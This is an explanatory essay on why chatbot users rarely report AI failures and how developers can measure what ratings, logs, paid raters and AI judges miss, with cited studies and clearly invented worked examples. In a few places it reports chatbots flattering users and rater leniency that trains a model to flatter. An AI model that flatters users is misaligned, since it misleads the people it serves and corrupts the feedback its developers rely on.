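### When silence pays

Only one of these sets of experiments asked about telling the business, and its mistakes favoured the customer. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux, Kim and colleagues, 2022) asked 303 people to imagine leaving a shop and noticing that they had paid $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. Their intention to report the error averaged 5.60 out of 7 if a cashier had served them, 5.03 if an AI had, and 4.48 if they had used an ordinary self-checkout machine. An earlier experiment with 128 people and a restaurant bill gave a similar result (5.00 for a waitress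 and 4.12 for an AI), though it asked whether they would take advantage of the error.

People expected to feel less guilty about keeping quiet when a machine had made the mistake, and guilt accounted for much of the difference in the researchers' analysis. They did not think the shop was any less likely to discover the error. In a third experiment, people who saw AI as more humanlike were somewhat more willing to report its error.

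These results do not carry over to failures that harm the user. An undercharged customer has nothing to forgive and would lose $15.21 by speaking up, while an overcharged customer would gain that amount. A closer parallel is a student whose AI tutor overpraises an essay. The student enjoys the mistake and may feel no duty to correct it. Giroux and colleagues did not test this, but it is another possible reason, unrelated to forgiveness, why flattering failures would be missing from the record.

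### Users who blame themselves

Users who think a failure was their own fault have little reason to complain about the AI. In *Falling out with AI-buddies*, Huang, Laporte and colleagues (2025) found that people blame themselves more when they see an AI assistant as a partner than as a servant. Huang's thesis contains an earlier, more detailed version of the work. In one experiment, 239 people read about an assistant called Q, which searched for an apartment without input from them. When all of its suggestions were disappointing, people introduced to Q as a partner rated their own responsibility at 5.19 out of 7, compared with 4.23 for those introduced to it as a servant. Both groups held Q about equally responsible.

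In a further experiment with 201 people, the partner group was less willing to use Q again after a failure (4.46 against 5.16), the opposite of what the researchers expected. Another experiment suggested that this was because they had lost confidence in their own ability to use AI. According to the published article, drawing attention to the AI's ability to learn can reduce these effects.

Such users might look forgiving to a developer at first, since they aren't angry with the AI, but they are also more likely to leave. None of these experiments measured complaints, though it is reasonable to infer that self-blame keeps people from making them.

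People also misplace blame in actual use. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 people ran into at least one operational error while using AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's Operator usually froze without an error message. Many users did not realise an error had occurred, and many blamed the lack of progress on incompatible websites, their computer's security settings or their own mistakes. Telling users that the agent had failed might produce more reports here than any change to the feedback form.

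### Effort, doubt and quick repair

Even users who blame the AI may find that reporting isn't worth the trouble. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) evaluated 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. Most of the others used a slightly modified general form for bugs or satisfaction, with no place to report problems such as biased or inaccurate answers. Many products let users comment on a single response, but few let them comment on a whole chat. A user whose chatbot gradually lost track of the task over twenty messages would have to pick one message to complain about.

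Sharma and colleagues tested whether people give more feedback when it is easier to give. After their interviews, they built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface with six feedback aids, and had 20 people complete one task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. This is good evidence that difficulty suppresses feedback, but the study covered corrections made during a task. People have more reason to correct a chatbot they still need than to report a failure to its developer afterwards.

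Users' doubt that anyone will act on a complaint is harder to measure. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) liked being told that they could flag bad results and that feedback helps improve AI tools. That suggests the message is worth trying, though people who like it won't necessarily send feedback.

Users can also doubt their own judgement. In two experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants never learned whether an assistant's claims were true. They found false claims less persuasive than true ones, but those with the unhelpful assistant eventually trusted it as much as others trusted the helpful one. The researchers suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they let a suspicion affect how they judge the assistant. Jake Moffatt, too, complained only after airline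 employees had contradicted the chatbot.

The most common reason users don't report a mistake may be that they can quickly get a better answer. Asking again takes a few seconds and may fix the problem, while a report takes longer and mostly benefits other people. Once the second answer is good, the user has little reason to go back and rate the first.

Researchers cannot separate all these causes using conversation logs alone. For instance, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) puts failures that users did not catch in the same category as those they did not react to.

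### Users who forgive and stay

The main objection to the idea that forgiveness weakens feedback is that forgiving users may complain more. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so more likely to complain. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which was under little pressure to improve because the customers most likely to complain had started sending their goods by lorry. Similarly, a chatbot user who forgives a mistake can still press thumbs-down on later ones, whereas an unforgiving user may switch to a rival without complaining.

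An example with invented numbers shows how strong this objection could be. Suppose that 100 users forgive failures, 100 do not, and each notices one failure a month. The unforgiving users report 5% of failures but leave after the first, so they send 5 reports. The forgiving users report only 2% but stay for a year, so they send 24. The developer gets 29 reports in total. If nobody forgave failures, all 200 users would leave after the first month, and the developer would get only 10 reports.

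But those 29 reports come from 1,300 noticed failures, a reporting rate of 2.2%, while the 10 reports would have come from 200, a rate of 5%. So forgiveness can give a developer more reports but a less complete record. The 29 reports would be more useful for finding new kinds of failure, but a team estimating how often its chatbot fails needs to know the reporting rate. It would badly underestimate the number of failures if it assumed that forgiving users report the same share of them as unforgiving users do.

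Interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) offer some evidence that people who feel AI has increased what they can do keep using it even after consequential errors. A chatbot made Rhonda, an American small-business owner, an investor presentation that almost embarrassed her, but she still felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

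This supports only the first half of the objection, since people who stay do not necessarily complain. Many of the interviewees regarded AI as unreliable but useful, which is close to tolerance. Hirschman's loyal customers complain because they hope to change something, and a chatbot user who never sees a thumbs-down change anything has little reason for that hope. Users may also leave for some tasks but not others. If a user keeps a chatbot for writing emails but takes legal questions elsewhere, they would still look loyal, but the developer would stop hearing from them about its legal mistakes.

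### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out whether forgiveness itself keeps people quiet, researchers would have to measure both how much people forgive a failure and whether they actually report it. They could recruit people to test an assistant on low-stakes tasks, after telling them that it will sometimes be wrong and that they will learn the study's full purpose at the end. Each tester would encounter a few failures that the researchers had chosen in advance, some blunt and some flattering. After each task, testers would check the answer against a reliable source so that everyone noticed any failure.

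The researchers would then give half of the testers, at random, a one-tap report button and the other half a long form. Testers would receive the same pay whether or not they reported anything. These invented results show the share of failures that testers might report if either forgiveness or effort alone explained the difference:

| | Long form | One tap |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgiveness keeps users quiet** | | |
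| Did not forgive | 5% | 40% |
| Forgave | 1% | 8% |
| **Only effort keeps users quiet** | | |
| Did not forgive | 5% | 40% |
| Forgave | 5% | 40% |

The experiment also needs far fewer testers with the button. Suppose that forgiving testers report half as often as the others. With the long form, the reporting rates would be 2.5% and 5%, and the approximation used earlier for the survey gives about 900 testers per group. With the button, the rates would be 20% and 40%, which requires only about 80 per group.

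Even a clear gap would not prove that forgiveness caused it, because easygoing people may both forgive more and complain less about everything. The researchers should also try to influence forgiveness directly, for example by showing an apology with an explanation to randomly chosen testers. An apology might suggest that the company already knows about the problem, which would give testers a separate reason not to report it. To check for this, the researchers could ask testers whether they think the company knows, and tell a random half that staff read every report. They should also ask testers whom they blame, and record who repeats the request and who comes back the following week.

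The timing of the forgiveness question can affect the results. If testers answer it before they have a chance to report, it may prompt them to complain. If they answer it afterwards, complaining may have changed how they feel. *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* (2026) describes three experiments on how companies handle complaints. In the first, participants rated their forgiveness only after reading that they had complained and received a response. A good response can lead people to forgive, so a survey taken at that point might find that complainers are the most forgiving users. The simplest solution is to ask half of the testers before they can report and the rest a day later, then check whether asking early changed how many reports they sent.

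No published study appears to have done all this. *Chatbots' effectiveness in service recovery* comes close on attitudes, with two scenario studies of 586 and 508 British consumers that measured both forgiveness and negative word of mouth. Its explanation is that people forgive the company more and criticise it less when its chatbot seems trustworthy. But trust could produce both effects separately, without forgiveness reducing the criticism. Sharma and colleagues come closest on effort, because they varied how easy it was to give feedback and observed what people did. Their comparison would need many more participants, a question about forgiveness and a report that goes to the developer.

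## Measuring what ratings and complaints miss

Even without such an experiment, a developer can find out how many failures its ratings and complaints miss. It has someone read an audit sample of conversations without seeing which ones users reported, and then compares the reader's findings with the reports. For the invented chatbot, a random 1,000 of the month's 10,000 conversations might look like this, assuming that users also report 0.2% of the conversations in which nothing went wrong:

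| | User reported a problem | User reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reader found a failure | 3 | 177 |
| Reader found no failure | 2 | 818 |

The top row gives the reporting rate, 3 out of 180 failures. The left column shows how reliable the reports are, with only 3 of the 5 concerning a real failure. Three reported failures are too few to show which kinds of failure users report, so the developer should also read every conversation that users reported that month.

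Published studies supply parts of this comparison. Some include an independent check for failures but no ratings, and others include ratings but no such check.

### Failures that leave no trace in the log

The largest independent measurement is in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, by Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access in exchange for the release of their anonymised chats. For the current version of the study, they excluded immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit chats, drew 100,000 English conversations at random from the rest, and had AI models label them. They counted a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration or repeating the request, and as invisible if the user gave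 no overt sign that anything had gone wrong.

| | First version (March 2026) | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Model that assigned the labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Conversations with a failure | 29,640 | 62,557 |
| Share of these that were invisible | 78% | 79% |
| Same share, if the user wrote more than one message | 54.7% | 50% |

In the revised version, another 12% of the failing conversations had only visible failures and 9% had both kinds, so a developer who searched the logs for complaints and corrections could find at most 21% of them. The study did not include ratings, but ratings alone would probably reveal far fewer, because rating a chatbot, unlike correcting it, is not a normal part of using it.

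Much of the 79% comes from people who wrote a single message. They made up 63% of the sample, and the log can't show how they reacted because their only message came before the answer. A rough calculation shows how much they matter. Call the failing conversations with one user message S and those with more M, and assume that every failure in S counts as invisible:

S + M = 62,557

S + 0.5 × M = 49,368

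This gives about 26,400 for M and 36,200 for S, so nearly three quarters of the invisible failures would come from users who wrote once and left. It also implies that 57% of one-message conversations failed, but in a separate random sample of 2,000 such conversations, the models found failures in only 41.7%. At that rate, one-message users would account for just over half of the invisible failures. The gap between the two rates is a reason to treat the total number of failures as very approximate.

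Leaving these users out creates a different problem, because objecting in the chat requires a second message. The 50% figure therefore excludes many silent users but keeps everyone who objected. The 79% figure is more useful for monitoring logs, because it is the share of failures that leave no trace there. The 50% figure is closer to how often people don't object to a failure while they are still talking to the chatbot.

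The labels are also less certain than they look. In the revised study, three AI models first tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error or a repeated request. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose the final label from a short report of these tags, without seeing the conversation. When GPT-5.4 did the same, the two models agreed on 94% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When both models read the conversations themselves, they agreed on only 86%, with a kappa of 0.62. Agreement may be higher with the reports partly because both models received the same report, including its mistakes. Agreement on the underlying tags was modest, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors.

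The evidence is weakest for the most common type of invisible failure, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway. In a walkaway, the conversation ends without resolving the user's problem, and the user doesn't say so. But a user who got what they needed may also leave without comment. When the two models read the conversations directly, they agreed only 49% of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway (kappa 0.16).

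For the first version, Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined 1,038 conversations labelled as containing a failure and confirmed the failure in 93% of them. This is some evidence that false alarms were uncommon, although two AIs can make the same mistakes. The check can't show how many failures the labelling missed, because it covered only conversations already labelled as failing.

The age of the logs affects the failure rate more than it affects users' silence. Potts and Sudhof gave the 2,000 one-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to the revised version, failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority were still invisible. The fall is good evidence of progress, even though Opus graded some of its own answers. The continued invisibility means little, because no user saw the new answers or could have objected to them.

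Visible failures differ in kind from invisible ones, which is perhaps the most useful result for someone judging a feedback record. They were especially common in software development, where users can often see that something doesn't work. In the first version's check, Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 20% of visible failures mainly to a lack of ability, compared with 1% to 5% for all but one type of invisible failure. It attributed the rest wholly or partly to how the chatbot behaved, such as guessing what the user wanted instead of asking. If ratings follow the same pattern, they will direct a team towards broken code and away from confident guesses. This selective non-reporting begins before users decide whether to submit a rating.

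None of this shows that users forgave the failures. One WildChat user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT said Baltimore. The user asked for the number, then for Chicago's, and ChatGPT gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. When the user asked again which city had the most, ChatGPT said Chicago. The user never mentioned the contradiction, but the questions suggest the user suspected a mistake and was checking. The user may have forgiven the mistake, expected it, or stopped caring once the right answer appeared.

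### One rating for every 180 turns

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied an AI assistant in the software that Google's developers use to write code. Users can rate each answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. From more than 10,000 users, the researchers randomly sampled 372 who had each made over 10 requests in nine weeks. These developers had about 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

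The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, classify the sentiment of every message that followed an answer. At first it misclassified pasted error logs as anger, so they had it separate the developer's own words from computer output. About 7% of turns were classified as negative and 1% as positive, so expressed sentiment was more than 13 times as common as ratings.

Two of the researchers checked the model by labelling a random sample of messages by hand. Its labels matched theirs in 75% of cases: 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. That is accurate enough to pick out conversations worth reading, but less good for counting unhappy users. If the 75% for neutral messages means that a quarter of those the model called neutral were not, then it missed the sentiment in about 6,700 of 27,000 messages, more than twice the 2,900 it flagged.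 This is a rough estimate because the sample was small, but it suggests that the model missed most reactions.

One reason may be that people often correct a chatbot without showing any emotion. For example, "Use the other library" is a correction, but it doesn't sound unhappy. Anthropic noticed a related problem when it checked its own sentiment labels. It explains that its classifier measures the emotional tone of the words, which can differ from the writer's opinion of the subject.

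Only 32 turns had both a rating and a clearly positive or negative reply, so developers rated about 1% of the answers they had visibly reacted to. Most of the 200 or so ratings were therefore on answers where the sentiment method found no clear sentiment, and a team that removed its rating buttons and relied on sentiment would lose that information.

Nam and colleagues also point out that sentiment reflects what users think of an answer, not whether it is right. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle bug. The method could not cover the third of conversations that had only one user message.

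Developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). The logs still held the earlier messages of developers who stopped using it, so the assistant's maker could learn what had bothered them.

### Repairs that never become reports

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, shows how often users run into trouble and deal with it themselves. It analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude website, drawn at random from two weeks in April and May 2026. The researchers, all at Stanford University, never saw the conversations. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and Anthropic sent them the totals.

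Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations. It meant anything that slowed the user's progress, including failures, vague requests and useful clarifying questions. The user alone caused 19.4% of the friction, almost always by leaving out something the model needed. The model alone caused 38.6%, mostly because it could not do what the user asked (28.5%) or made something up (8.3%). In the remaining 42.0%, the model misinterpreted an incomplete request, and the two problems made each other worse. The model therefore contributed to friction in about 40% of all conversations.

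Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In about half they corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing, and in 22.3% they reworded the request. Potts and Sudhof found no reaction to 79% of failures, but both findings can be true because the two studies start from different sets of conversations. Friction is trouble that is visible in the conversation. A failure causes no friction if, for example, a chatbot gives a wrong refund rule and the customer thanks it and leaves.

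Users who correct a chatbot may not report its mistake, because the chatbot can act on the correction at once. Corrections also often work. Conversations ended productively 76.8% of the time when users corrected a factual error and 81.5% of the time when they challenged the model's reasoning. Once users have a good answer, they have little reason to go back and rate the bad one, and a thumbs-down might feel unfair or out of date.

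If users mainly report failures they can't fix themselves, ratings will over-represent those failures. For instance, when users removed an image and then rewrote their request, 40.4% of conversations ended unproductively. A team that read only complaints might see many about images and few about factual errors that users corrected themselves, even if the factual errors were more common and some other users had believed them.

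Searching for angry messages would not help much either, because Claude classed users as rude in only 0.9% of the conversations. It classed them as blunt, meaning they gave terse commands without softening, in 81.5%. People seem to correct chatbots in much the same tone they use to give them instructions.

These figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own conversations. Shao and colleagues tested each question on 10 WildChat conversations. An AI's labels at first matched their own only 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until all of the labels matched. That final match is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere, because the sample was very small and the researchers had used the same conversations to improve the questions. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat has more casual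 and creative use. The finding that friction is probably common is more reliable than the exact split between user and model, which comes from grouping free-text answers. Anthropic advises against using the size of such groups to measure how common something is.

### The noise in implicit feedback

If users correct a chatbot far more often than they rate it, the obvious remedy is to collect the corrections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how well this works in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a set of chats from a website where people compare models. Their broad definition of feedback included rewording a request or asking for missing detail. They found feedback almost everywhere in long conversations, including in 85 of 86 WildChat messages from the fifth user message on.

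Even with the researchers' improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It was a small, cheap model even at the time, and a current one should do better. But even the human annotators did not fully agree with each other (kappa 0.70), because it can be hard to tell a complaint from a new request. "Now make it shorter" might mean that the first version was too long, or that the user wants a second version for another purpose.

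Positive feedback could also be misleading. In the LMSYS conversations, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and in both datasets they were slightly more toxic. The researchers found that some users praised the model for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue. A developer who counted this praise as success would be rewarding the model for a failure. Negative feedback had less of this problem, since few complaints seem to have come from people whom the chatbot had rightly refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

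Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the feedback, with mixed results. One model, Vicuna, scored 6.86 on a test of 80 short questions when trained on answers written using the content of users' complaints, compared with 6.38 when trained on answers written without it. On a harder test taken from real requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They found that revised answers written with the user's feedback fixed the problem the user had raised significantly more often than those written without it, yet AI judges often preferred the unfixed answer. This is a serious objection to the training results, because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score both tests. Liu and colleagues'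 own results on the LMSYS conversations support the objection. An automatic scorer preferred the answer written with the complaint only 19% of the time when it saw just the original request, but 48% of the time when it also saw the complaint. So the answers often gave users what they had asked for, but the scorer could not detect this without the complaint.

The objection doesn't help with detection, though, because a developer might still miss most of the feedback, even if it may be very useful once found. For now, it makes more sense to collect conversations that probably contain a failure and have someone read them than to treat the number of detected complaints as a failure rate.

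Users' behaviour can provide signals as well as their words. *UXBench* (2026) found likes and dislikes extremely sparse in 400,000 random turns, so it added signs such as complaining, repeating a request, or sending the next message too soon to have read the answer. It set the threshold for "too soon" from what users did before they pressed dislike. This is a reasonable starting point, but a threshold set this way finds more users who behave like those who press dislike, and users who forgive an error or believe it may behave quite differently.

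The absence of a positive signal is just as hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a satisfied user may not copy an answer, and that some responses are more likely to draw a reaction than others. People copy code and recipes but have little reason to copy a reassuring answer about a headache. A team that measured quality by copying would therefore conclude that its chatbot was worse at reassuring people than at giving recipes.

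### What to ask, when, and whom

Logs don't show what users thought, so a team will also want to ask them. The usual thumbs-up button in effect measures whether users liked the answer, and a user who has forgiven a mistake or been flattered by the chatbot can honestly click it. "Was anything wrong?" is a better question for recording failures, because a forgiving user can point out an error without feeling that they are punishing anyone. It should offer at least three answers: yes, no and "I haven't checked". Jake Moffatt would have had to choose the last when the airline's chatbot gave him the wrong refund rule. If a high share of users chose it, the company would know how little its ratings mean.

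The wording of a question can also prompt reports of problems that never happened. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name the problem in each conversation, without letting it answer that there was none, it will find one every time. That warning is about a language model, but asking people "what went wrong?" could well have a similar effect.

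Suppose the invented chatbot asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether anything was wrong, and all of them answer. Of the 180 who had a failure, the 90 who noticed it say yes. So do 10% of the 820 who had no failure, perhaps because they disliked a correct answer. The team gets 172 reports, which is close to the true number of 180, but the survey missed half of the failures and almost half of the reports are false. The team could discover this only by reading the conversations behind the answers, including some where the user reported no problem. It could also show each wording to a random half of users and compare the answers to both with what the readers find.

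Users who give feedback straight away remember the exchange but don't yet know its consequences. Anthropic studied conversations that might undermine users' own judgement and found that people tended to rate them well in the moment but poorly once they seemed to have acted on them. If the team waits a week to ask, more users will know whether the answer worked, but some will have forgotten it, forgiven it or left. Later feedback is probably more useful for a refund rule or a legal question, though the timing hardly matters for a joke.

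The team must also decide whom to ask. A permanent button collects answers from people who look for it, while a prompt shown after randomly chosen conversations also reaches people who never would. With the random prompt, the team knows how many people it asked, so it can count those who didn't answer. Some teams may prefer to ask whenever a user rewords a request, since that will catch more failures per prompt. They should keep those answers separate from the random ones, because those failures are already visible in the log.

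| Method | What it is good for | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you like it?" | Unhelpful or irritating answers | Errors that users forgave or enjoyed |
| "Was anything wrong?" | Errors that users noticed, even if they forgave them | Unnoticed errors; complaints about correct answers |
| Asking at once | Details that users soon forget | Consequences that appear later |
| Asking a week later | Advice that users have acted on | Users who have forgotten or left |
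| Prompting at random | Users who never volunteer feedback | People who ignore the prompt |
| Prompting after a reworded request | Details of a failure the user is trying to fix | Users who noticed nothing or said nothing |
| Reading messages for implicit feedback | Repairs that never become ratings | One-message conversations; polite or ambiguous corrections |

Asking for ratings interrupts users. Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of ratings to developers' lack of motivation to stop working, and users who are prompted too often may start to dismiss the prompts or click on anything to make them disappear. The severity of this problem depends mostly on the size of the product. Suppose 500 people each have 20 of the invented chatbot's 10,000 monthly conversations, and one in five prompts is answered. If the chatbot asks after one conversation in 10, each person gets two prompts a month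 and the team receives 200 answers, about 18 of them from people who noticed a failure. If it asks after one conversation in 100, each person gets a prompt about every five months, which probably wouldn't bother anyone, but the team receives only 20 answers and perhaps two noticed failures. A service with a million conversations a month could ask just as rarely and still receive 2,000 answers. Teams with smaller products may do better to spend the effort on reading conversations.

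### What reading costs in privacy

Reading conversations raises privacy concerns because people tell chatbots things they would not put in a complaint form, and some methods collect more than text. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 59 paid participants let researchers record their mouse movements and, through their webcams, where they were looking. With this information, a model predicted which response a person preferred with 64% accuracy, up from 55% with the text alone. That is a useful gain for a laboratory study, but probably few customers would let a company record them through a webcam for an improvement of that size.

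Anthropic's system for the Stanford study takes a more cautious approach. Claude reads the conversations, people see only totals and descriptions of large groups, and the system drops any group that is too small. According to Anthropic, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not. But mislabelled conversations are hard to catch because no person reads them.

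A developer can ask some users for permission to have a person read their conversations, then check the AI's labels against that reading. Users who agree will most likely have fewer conversations about health, money or their marriage than those who refuse. The labels would then be least tested in the conversations where an unreported failure could do the most harm. Removing names and other identifying details before anyone reads the conversations may persuade more people to agree, but it can also remove the detail that made an answer wrong.

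Even with everyone's permission, chat logs don't show what happens after the user closes the chat. Anthropic set out to measure 24 behaviours that make for good use of AI, but could observe only 11 of them in conversations because the others happen elsewhere. Similarly, a customer who cites a chatbot's refund rule at the check-in desk learns there whether it was true, but the developer finds out only if it asks later or the customer comes back to complain.

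## Checking paid raters and AI judges for leniency

An audit's accuracy depends on the people or AI models that read the sample. The reader who checked 1,000 of the invented chatbot's conversations found 180 failures. If a more generous or less careful reader had found only 90, the chatbot's failure rate would have appeared to be 9% instead of 18%. Developers also pay people to score and compare responses, and they give much of this work to AI judges, which are language models that grade AI outputs.

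A paid rater who passes a bad response either missed the problem or was lenient, meaning they noticed it but applied a softer standard than the agreed one. Neither is forgiveness, because a rater, unlike a user, usually had no need for the answer, loses nothing if it is wrong, and is paid to object. Telling raters to be stricter may correct leniency, but it won't help someone who sees nothing wrong with the answer. Both errors make scores too high, so a high score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

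### Leniency, severity and halo effects

Researchers in educational testing have studied raters for about a century, because a student's grade should not depend on who marked the essay. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) explain in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that severe raters consistently give lower scores than other raters, whatever the quality of the work, and lenient raters give higher ones. Because this definition compares raters with each other, nobody looks lenient if everyone on a team is too generous by the same amount. A developer therefore also needs an outside standard, such as a set of responses that experts have scored carefully.

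A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences scores that should be separate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measures it as the correlation among a rater's sub-scores that the real quality of the work does not explain. For example, a rater may give an answer a higher score for accuracy because it reads well, or a lower one because it is clumsily written, even if its facts are correct.

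### A strict rater and a lenient rater

The many-facet Rasch model separates the quality of a response from the severity of the person who scored it. In its simplest form, the rater either passes or fails the response:

log(chance of a pass ÷ chance of a fail) = quality − difficulty − severity

The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 when a pass and a fail are equally likely and positive when a pass is more likely. Each item, meaning each question the rater answers, has its own difficulty, since it may be harder to pass on accuracy than on grammar. For longer scales, such as 1 to 7, the model adds a threshold for each step.

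Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5, response A has a quality of 1.5, and response B has a quality of 0.5. The strict rater has a severity of 1, and the lenient rater has a severity of −1.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | Log-odds 0, passes 50% of the time | Log-odds 2, passes 88% of the time |
| Response B | Log-odds −1, passes 27% of the time | Log-odds 1, passes 73% of the time |
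| Lead of A over B in log-odds | 1 | 1 |

A developer who saw the pass rate for response A rise from 50% to 88% might celebrate an improvement when only the rater had changed. But A leads B by the same amount with either rater, because the rater's severity counts equally against both:

(1.5 − 0.5 − severity) − (0.5 − 0.5 − severity) = 1

Constant leniency inflates absolute scores but cancels out when one rater compares two responses, though it cancels exactly only in log-odds. In percentage points, A's lead is 23 with the strict rater and 15 with the lenient one, and a rater who gave everything full marks would hide the difference. Asking the rater directly which response is better avoids this problem.

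Leniency also doesn't cancel out if different people score the two responses. If the strict rater scores A and the lenient rater scores B, B looks better (73% against 50%). Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found signs of this in 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. A model called T5 had the highest average rating among the AI systems. After the researchers adjusted for the raters' habits, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. Many of the scores for one of the two had come from unusually harsh raters. The researchers acknowledge that the result is a proof of concept. Many summaries had only one rater, and the researchers fitted their statistical model to each system separately, which makes it less certain that the adjusted scores share one scale.

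Having the same rater compare both responses does not cancel out leniency towards one kind of error. Suppose that B flatters the user, A does not, and the rater unconsciously adds 1.5 to the score of anything flattering. A's lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 0.5. If the rater's choices follow the same formula as passes and fails, the rater picks A only 38% of the time instead of 73%. Hiring more raters with the same leniency would make the wrong answer look more certain, and a model trained on their choices would learn to flatter.

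### Errors that human raters miss

In an early study of chatbot ratings, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, another scored their quality, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers seem to have overlooked these errors rather than excused them, because they only had to say whether an error was present, not how much it mattered.

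In the same paper, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in answers that a model had written for a different request, although these answers were only off topic and should have been no less accurate. This is likely a halo effect. Factual errors also lowered an answer's overall quality score much less than a refusal did. The raters may have been lenient towards factual errors or may not have noticed them. The study's data can't show which, because one group scored quality and another marked errors.

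In translation, where researchers have long paid people to mark errors one by one, the number of errors depends heavily on who is looking and for how long. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three sets of annotations of the same English to Russian translations:

| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
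|---|---|---|---|
| Standard annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Better-qualified annotators, same method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators, more detailed method | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

Most of the gap is probably missed errors, because the standard annotators fell furthest behind on major errors, such as those that seriously change the meaning, and they had little reason to let those pass knowingly. Some of the gap may still be leniency, since a hurried annotator might see an awkward phrase and let it go. The missed errors also made the translation sources harder to compare. The standard annotators' overall scores could not separate seven of the eight sources, while the professionals' scores sorted the eight into seven levels.

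Better evidence that raters miss errors comes from asking people to review their own work. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed errors they had marked earlier, without being told whose marks they were. They deleted about 10% of the marks and added 30% more in Chinese to English and 41% more in English to German. Each translator presumably applied much the same standard both times, so most of the additions were probably errors they had missed. Annotators of summaries miss errors too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a second check of 500 summaries that annotators had labelled as factually consistent. A language model suggested possible errors, people checked them, and the researchers found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries.

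Raters who mark more errors are not always more accurate, though. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-checked 108 error annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task and judged only 45.3% correct. A developer who rewards raters for finding more errors may just get more false alarms.

Raters also disagree for reasons other than leniency or inattention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no settled opinion to report, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from data of the kind used to train chatbots, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Adjusting for severity with the Rasch model can't fix such data, because the model assumes that each rater's severity is reasonably stable.

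### Generous and harsh AI judges

AI judges can seem accurate while approving almost everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 students' faulty Python programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, while a judge that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues call this tendency to approve "agreeableness", but their results don't show whether the judges noticed the bad feedback and excused it or never noticed it.

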